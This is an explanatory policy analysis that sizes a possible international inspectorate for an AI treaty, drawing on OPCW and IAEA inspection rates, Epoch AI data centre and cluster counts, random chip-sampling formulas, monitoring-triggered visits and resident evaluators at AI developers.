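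Epoch AI's database includes sites of roughly 100 megawatts or more at full build-out, with a lower threshold outside the United States, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the database covers 45 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 78 per cent. If the remaining capacity were in sites of the same average size, there would be about 220 sites worldwide, or between 130 and 330 given that interval. Much of the remaining capacity is probably in smaller sites, which would raise the total but not necessarily the number above 100 megawatts.

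A second option is to count clusters, which are groups of chips that work together. One data centre can hold several. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes a separate database that listed more than 500 clusters in March 2026. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* says that some new clusters will be missing and that Epoch AI keeps its data on Chinese clusters private to protect its sources.

The number of clusters depends heavily on the minimum size. In January 2026 the world had computing capacity equal to more than 15 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Fifteen million chips could fill at most 150 clusters of 100,000 chips, 1,500 of 10,000, or 15,000 of 1,000. The real numbers would be lower because many clusters are much larger than the minimum, but these maximums rise as manufacturers deliver more chips.

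States could instead require declarations from companies, covering every developer that trains a model with more than a set amount of computation. The figure of twenty developers is only an assumption, used to show the effect on staffing. Inspectors would visit each developer's offices and the machines it uses. The machines could be difficult to find, because AI companies often rent capacity from other firms, and Epoch AI says the arrangement for a particular data centre is often secret.

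| What counts as a site | Number | Inspectors at OCPF rates | At Schedule 2 rates | At Schedule 1 rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five largest AI data centres | 5 | Under 1 | Under 1 | 1 |
| Developers above a computation threshold | 20 (assumed) | Under 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Large AI data centres that Epoch AI lists | 99 | 1 | 9 | 23 |
| Large AI data centres worldwide | 220 (rough) | 2 | 21 | 51 |
| Clusters that Epoch AI lists | 500 | 4 | 47 | 116 |
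| Clusters equal to 10,000 H100s or more | 1,500 at most | 11 | 140 | 350 |
| Clusters equal to 1,000 H100s or more | 15,000 at most | 110 | 1,400 | 3,500 |

Lowering the threshold from 10,000 chips to 1,000 could multiply the inspectorate's staff by ten, nearly as much as switching from OCPF inspection rates to Schedule 2 rates would.

A high size threshold would miss less dangerous activity among data centres than among chemical plants, where size is a poor guide to danger. The five largest data centres have 28 per cent of the power capacity of all 99 on Epoch AI's list. If the rule covered only the largest training runs, inspecting a few dozen sites might be enough. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, so a fixed threshold would miss more dangerous work over time. Baker argues that states would ideally update the threshold for this reason.

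The number of sites is also rising. Epoch AI's *Data centers* listed 86 in mid-September 2026, 96 by 27 November and 99 three days later. Part of this growth came from Epoch AI finding existing sites it had missed. But Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) counted 84 new proposals for data centres above 100 megawatts in the first half of 2026. Not all of these would be for AI, and developers will probably abandon some. If half became declarable AI sites, those 42 sites would need only about four more inspectors at Schedule 2 rates.

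Baker suggests that states could also cap the number of specialised AI data centres they authorise if demand grew too fast for inspectors to keep up.

### Fewer and larger sites

The chemical treaty's coverage rates are low partly because it applies to so many sites. Visiting all 5,072 sites once a year would take about 1,600 inspectors at the average workload of 2024. Visiting 99 AI data centres once a year would take about 50 inspectors, even if each visit used as many inspector-days as a visit to a Schedule 2 site. With so few sites, there is little reason to accept 32 years between visits.

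Each site would be much larger, though. The average site on Epoch AI's list has a capacity of about 160 megawatts and would have cost about $6 billion to build and equip, at the group's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt. Two inspectors could not examine hundreds of thousands of chips in a day.

If inspectors could choose chips at random, they would not have to check every one. If 1 per cent of a site's chips were missing or had been tampered with, checking about 230 would give a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one such chip. The number would be almost the same at a site with 100,000 chips as at one with a million. Random sampling is less helpful if the violation involves only a few chips, or if the chips are all in order and the problem is what they are computing.

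AI inspectors would have another advantage over the OPCW. Large data centres are easy to see from above, so inspectors could compile their own list to compare with governments' declarations, whereas the OPCW has no independent list of chemical plants. Epoch AI finds data centres in satellite images by their cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations, and then looks for building and air-quality permits. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's researchers searched images of the county and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

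This would make it hard for a government to leave a very large site off its declaration by mistake, and fairly hard to do so on purpose, but it works less well for smaller sites. The standard Amazon building has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Images also can't show who is using the chips. A data centre can divide its capacity among many customers, so a forbidden training run could take up a small part of a site that otherwise does ordinary work.

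### Violations without residue

A reactor that has made nerve agent may retain traces of it, but a developer that trains a forbidden model can copy the finished files elsewhere and delete the originals, leaving the same racks of chips as before. Inspectors could have very little chance of recognising the violation even if they arrived the next day.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that chemical inspectors check whether a substance is present, while AI inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. They contrast sarin, which has no civilian use, with a group of chips that can train both medical models and cyberweapons. The contrast is fair for Schedule 1 chemicals but less convincing for OCPFs, because an inspector at a pesticide plant also has to judge general-purpose equipment.

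Inspectors could check the hardware instead of the model. Baker's proposal relies on chips with built-in mechanisms that would help inspectors verify compliance. The inspectors' main job would be to confirm that the chips are where the owner says they are and that nobody has tampered with them. These physical checks are much closer to what arms inspectors already do. But Baker says that making the mechanisms secure, private and affordable would require further research.

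Until such chips are in use, copying the chemical inspection rates would probably give too few inspectors. Nobody has measured how often either kind of inspector would recognise a violation, but if chemical inspectors recognised half and AI inspectors one in ten, AI inspectors would need five times as many visits for the same chance of catching a violator. For 500 sites at Schedule 2 rates, that would mean about 230 inspectors instead of 47.

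More intrusive visits could also improve recognition, but companies would worry about spies obtaining their software and data. Baker replies that states have accepted comparable risks. Nearly all states disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and Russia let each other's inspectors stand close to missiles and count the warheads under a soft cover that hid their design. An equivalent for AI would let an inspector check that a chip is genuine without reading what is on it.

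### A faster industry

AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while the chemical treaty's procedures from 1997 still largely work. If inspectors visited AI sites as rarely as they visit OCPFs, at least 16 such cycles would pass between visits to a site. Even the Schedule 1 interval of 2.5 years is longer than the slowest cycle.

Visiting each of 500 sites once per cycle would take many more people:

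| Interval between visits | Inspectors, if a visit takes 8.3 inspector-days | Inspectors, if it takes 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 59 | 127 |
| 12 months | 118 | 255 |
| 6 months | 236 | 509 |

Data centres change more slowly than AI models. The largest take somewhat less than two years to go from empty land to operation, according to Epoch AI, so inspectors could check layouts and chip inventories every year or two without missing much. Tests of what the newest models can do would have to be much more frequent, so the same inspectorate might need separate schedules and staff for hardware and models.

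Declarations would have to arrive faster too. An OCPF that starts production in January may not appear in a declaration until March of the following year. An AI developer could train and release a model in less time. Inspection procedures would also need regular revision, and they would soon be out of date if every change required a treaty amendment. States could leave technical details to the inspectorate's governing council, although some governments would be reluctant to give it that much power.

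### Inspectors who could earn more elsewhere

According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, inspectors at the OPCW and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks civilian nuclear material, earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers who develop the most advanced AI earn $500,000 to $3 million. They also say the OPCW loses expertise because it limits employment to seven years. An AI inspectorate with the same limit would have to replace a seventh of its inspectors every year.

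Paying 47 inspectors $500,000 each would cost $23.5 million a year, compared with about $6 million at the top of the present pay range. Paying them $3 million each would cost $141 million, more than the OPCW's entire budget. These sums are small compared with the roughly $6 billion cost of a single large data centre. The difficulty is more political than financial, since governments that argue over a few extra chemical inspections may not want to pay international officials several times what their own senior civil servants earn.

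Most inspectors might not need to be leading AI engineers. A technician can compare a chip's identifier with a list, check a seal or look for a hidden server room. If 12 of the 47 inspectors earned $500,000 for judging models and the other 35 earned $130,000, the total would be about $10.6 million. This is cheaper, but it depends on the treaty mainly covering hardware. Companies could also still hire the 12 specialists, who would know how inspectors work and what rival companies are doing.

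### Monitoring first, visits second

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari's 2026 design would use a monitoring network to collect data on electricity use, chip exports and patterns in cloud computing use, along with any data that companies chose to share. Inspectors would visit a site if the network's data showed an anomaly or a member state asked them to. They would also make routine visits to the most important sites, but the design would not rely mainly on these. It came out of a two-day event in April organised by the Alva Myrdal Centre, an arms control research centre at Uppsala University, and draws on the centre's database of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties.

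They base this partly on other treaties. In their data, international inspectorates use remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of arrangements in which states inspect each other, and 47.4 per cent of the multilateral mechanisms use an institution's inspectors, compared with 4.9 per cent of the bilateral ones. These figures show what governments have been willing to agree to. They are weaker evidence that the arrangements catch violations, because a treaty can provide for cameras that miss them.

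The design's most unusual feature is an automatic trigger for challenge inspections. If the monitoring data showed a large enough anomaly in the use of computing power, inspectors could go in without one government having to accuse another. No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the chemical treaty, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that states tend not to request them when the violator has a powerful ally. An automatic trigger would avoid that problem, but governments would have to accept inspections in advance without knowing when or where they would happen.

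With this system, the number of visits would depend on how often the alarm went off. If each of 500 sites set it off once a year, and each visit took 8.3 inspector-days, the inspectorate would need 118 inspectors for these visits. If each site set it off once every ten years, it would need only 12. A more sensitive alarm would catch more violations, but it would also send inspectors to many sites where a company had only installed new equipment or taken on a large customer. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave the alarm's calibration to later work, so nobody can yet say how many inspectors their design would need.

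Baker describes a different system, in which every advanced AI chip would have a unique identifier and states would report each chip's location. Inspectors would pick identifiers at random and ask the data centre to produce the chips. Cameras would monitor for removals or tampering, and satellite images could reveal undeclared construction. Baker counts at least five layers of defence against a large secret collection of chips and three against tampering at declared sites. He presents the system as a demonstration that existing methods could work, not as a policy recommendation.

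This would add chip factories to the list of sites. In 2023 Baker found that four leading manufacturers each reported fewer than 20 modern plants, so the number added would be modest. But he suggests continuously monitoring the plants' gates for undeclared shipments, which takes more staff than occasional visits.

### Staff who stay on site

Inspectors have watched factory gates year-round before. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for 13 years and checked every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

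In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators should work inside AI developers. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. Because these commitments are voluntary, a company can ask the evaluators to leave, which may put them in a weaker position than inspectors it must admit under a treaty.

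The OPCW's figure of 35 field days a year does not apply to staff stationed permanently at a site, who are there on most working days. With permanent staff, the size of the inspectorate depends on how many sites have a team and how many people are in each team. Keeping one post occupied around the clock takes about 5.5 people if each works 1,600 hours a year.

| Staff needed | 2 developers | 20 developers | 99 data centres | 500 clusters |
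|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two evaluators in office hours | 4 | 40 | 198 | 1,000 |
| One post around the clock | 11 | 110 | 545 | 2,750 |
| A team of 30, as at Votkinsk | 60 | 600 | 2,970 | 15,000 |

OPCW inspectors continuously monitored the plants destroying chemical weapons, which took about 1,030 inspector-days per plant in 2012, compared with about eight for a Schedule 1 facility in 2024. Monitoring 99 data centres as closely as those destruction plants would take about 102,000 inspector-days a year, 29 times as many as the OPCW used for all its missions in 2024.

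Permanent staff are more practical at developers than at every data centre. Forty people could cover 20 companies during office hours, while visiting 500 clusters at Schedule 2 rates would take 47 inspectors. Permanent staff could also follow a model while engineers were training it, which addresses the lack of residue and the speed of change better than a visit every few years. But they would see only what happened at companies that had let them in. They might also become too friendly with the engineers they worked beside, so an inspectorate would probably want to rotate them.

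An inspectorate could combine the two approaches by putting large teams only at the most important sites. Thirty people at each of the five largest data centres would require 150 people in total. Another 21 could visit 220 other data centres at Schedule 2 rates.

### The nuclear comparison

Nuclear inspectors visit their sites far more often than chemical inspectors do. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 activities at more than 1,400 facilities and locations, according to El Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, a news report on the agency's annual statement.

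The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reports that inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2023, when the numbers of activities and sites were about the same as in 2024. This allows a rough comparison with the OPCW:

| | OPCW industry inspections, 2024 | IAEA, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | 5,072 | About 1,300 |
| Visits or verification activities | 200 | About 3,000 |
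| Visits per site | 0.04 | 2.3 |
| Days per visit | 11 | 4.7 |
| Days per site | 0.4 | 10.8 |
| Inspectors for 500 AI sites | 6 | About 150 |

The average nuclear site gets more inspection time than even a Schedule 1 chemical facility, which received about eight inspector-days in 2024. The last row assumes each inspector spends 35 days in the field and the two organisations count days the same way. If the IAEA counts a day with two inspectors only once, its true workload is higher. The averages also hide large differences between sites.

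The IAEA supplements its visits to nuclear sites with other monitoring. In 2025 it maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals and acquired over 2,800 satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). A seal can show that nobody has opened a container since the last visit. An AI inspectorate could seal racks of chips, but the chips could still run a forbidden program without anyone touching them.

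Baker used the nuclear figures to argue that inspecting AI would be affordable. He cited estimates of 100 to 1,000 large data centres, noting that only some would hold advanced AI chips, and compared these with the roughly 2,900 inspections the IAEA made each year in 2019 and 2020. The same number of inspections would allow nearly six visits a year to each of 500 sites, or about 29 to each of 99. The comparison supports his conclusion about cost, since states already pay for this much nuclear inspection. Whether they would pay as much for AI depends on how seriously they take the danger, and Baker wrote that AI security was a relatively low priority at the time.

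Even frequent visits can leave it unclear whether a state has undeclared material. El Balad reports that 138 of the states under IAEA safeguards in 2025 had both a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. The agency concluded that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful use in 75 of them. In the other 63, it could conclude this only for declared material, because it was still assessing whether there was any undeclared material.

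### Why a budget cannot show that a rate is adequate

In 2024 the OPCW completed all 200 industry inspections it had budgeted for, but this does not show that 200 was enough to catch or deter a violator.

The sizing rule has the same weakness when it uses the OPCW's rates. If states had paid for only 100 inspections, with the same mix of sites, the rule would have given half as many AI inspectors, although the danger from AI would not have changed. The results of 4, 47 and 116 inspectors are estimates of the staff needed to match the effort that governments fund for chemicals, not the staff needed to detect violations of an AI treaty.

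Using the IAEA's rates instead would give a larger number but wouldn't solve the problem, because money limits the IAEA's work too. Its safeguards chief, Massimo Aparo, has spoken of limited resources. An inspectorate can also do all its scheduled work and still miss the most important violation. Baker notes that Iraq came close to developing nuclear weapons despite inspections, which concentrated on the facilities it had declared. Governments strengthened the nuclear system after discovering this.

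A better starting point is the violation that inspectors need to find. Baker gives a formula for the number of chips they would have to check each year:

*n* = *F* × log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *M* / *N*)

Here *p* is the desired chance of detecting the violation, *M* is the number of chips it would involve, *N* is the total number of declared chips, and *F* is the number of times a year inspectors repeat the check. In his example, Baker deliberately assumed a very large total of 2.5 billion chips. Inspectors would then need about 58,000 checks a year to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a violation involving 100,000 chips.

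With today's stock the task is much smaller. If there were 15 million declared chips and a violation involved 100,000, inspectors would need to check only about 345 a year. But these would be chosen at random, so if the chips were divided equally among 500 sites, inspectors would have to visit about 250 of them. At 8.3 inspector-days per visit, that would require 59 inspectors.

| Chips in the violation | How often inspectors repeat the check | Chips checked per year | Site visits per year | Inspectors |
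|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Once a year | 345 | 250 | 59 |
| 10,000 | Once a year | 3,450 | 500 | 118 |
| 100,000 | Every month | 4,130 | 3,000 | About 700 |

Monthly inspections would make sense if a developer could complete a forbidden training run in a few weeks and then put the chips back as they were. But they would require so many inspectors that states would probably prefer cameras or remote checks, with visits only where something looked wrong.

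These estimates assume that inspectors always recognise a missing or altered chip, and that everyone agrees on how many chips make a serious violation. Governments may well dispute both assumptions, but stating them would still let governments see what they lose by paying for 30 inspectors instead of 59. The formula also covers only chips that states have declared. Finding undeclared chips would depend on satellite images, electricity data and factory production records.
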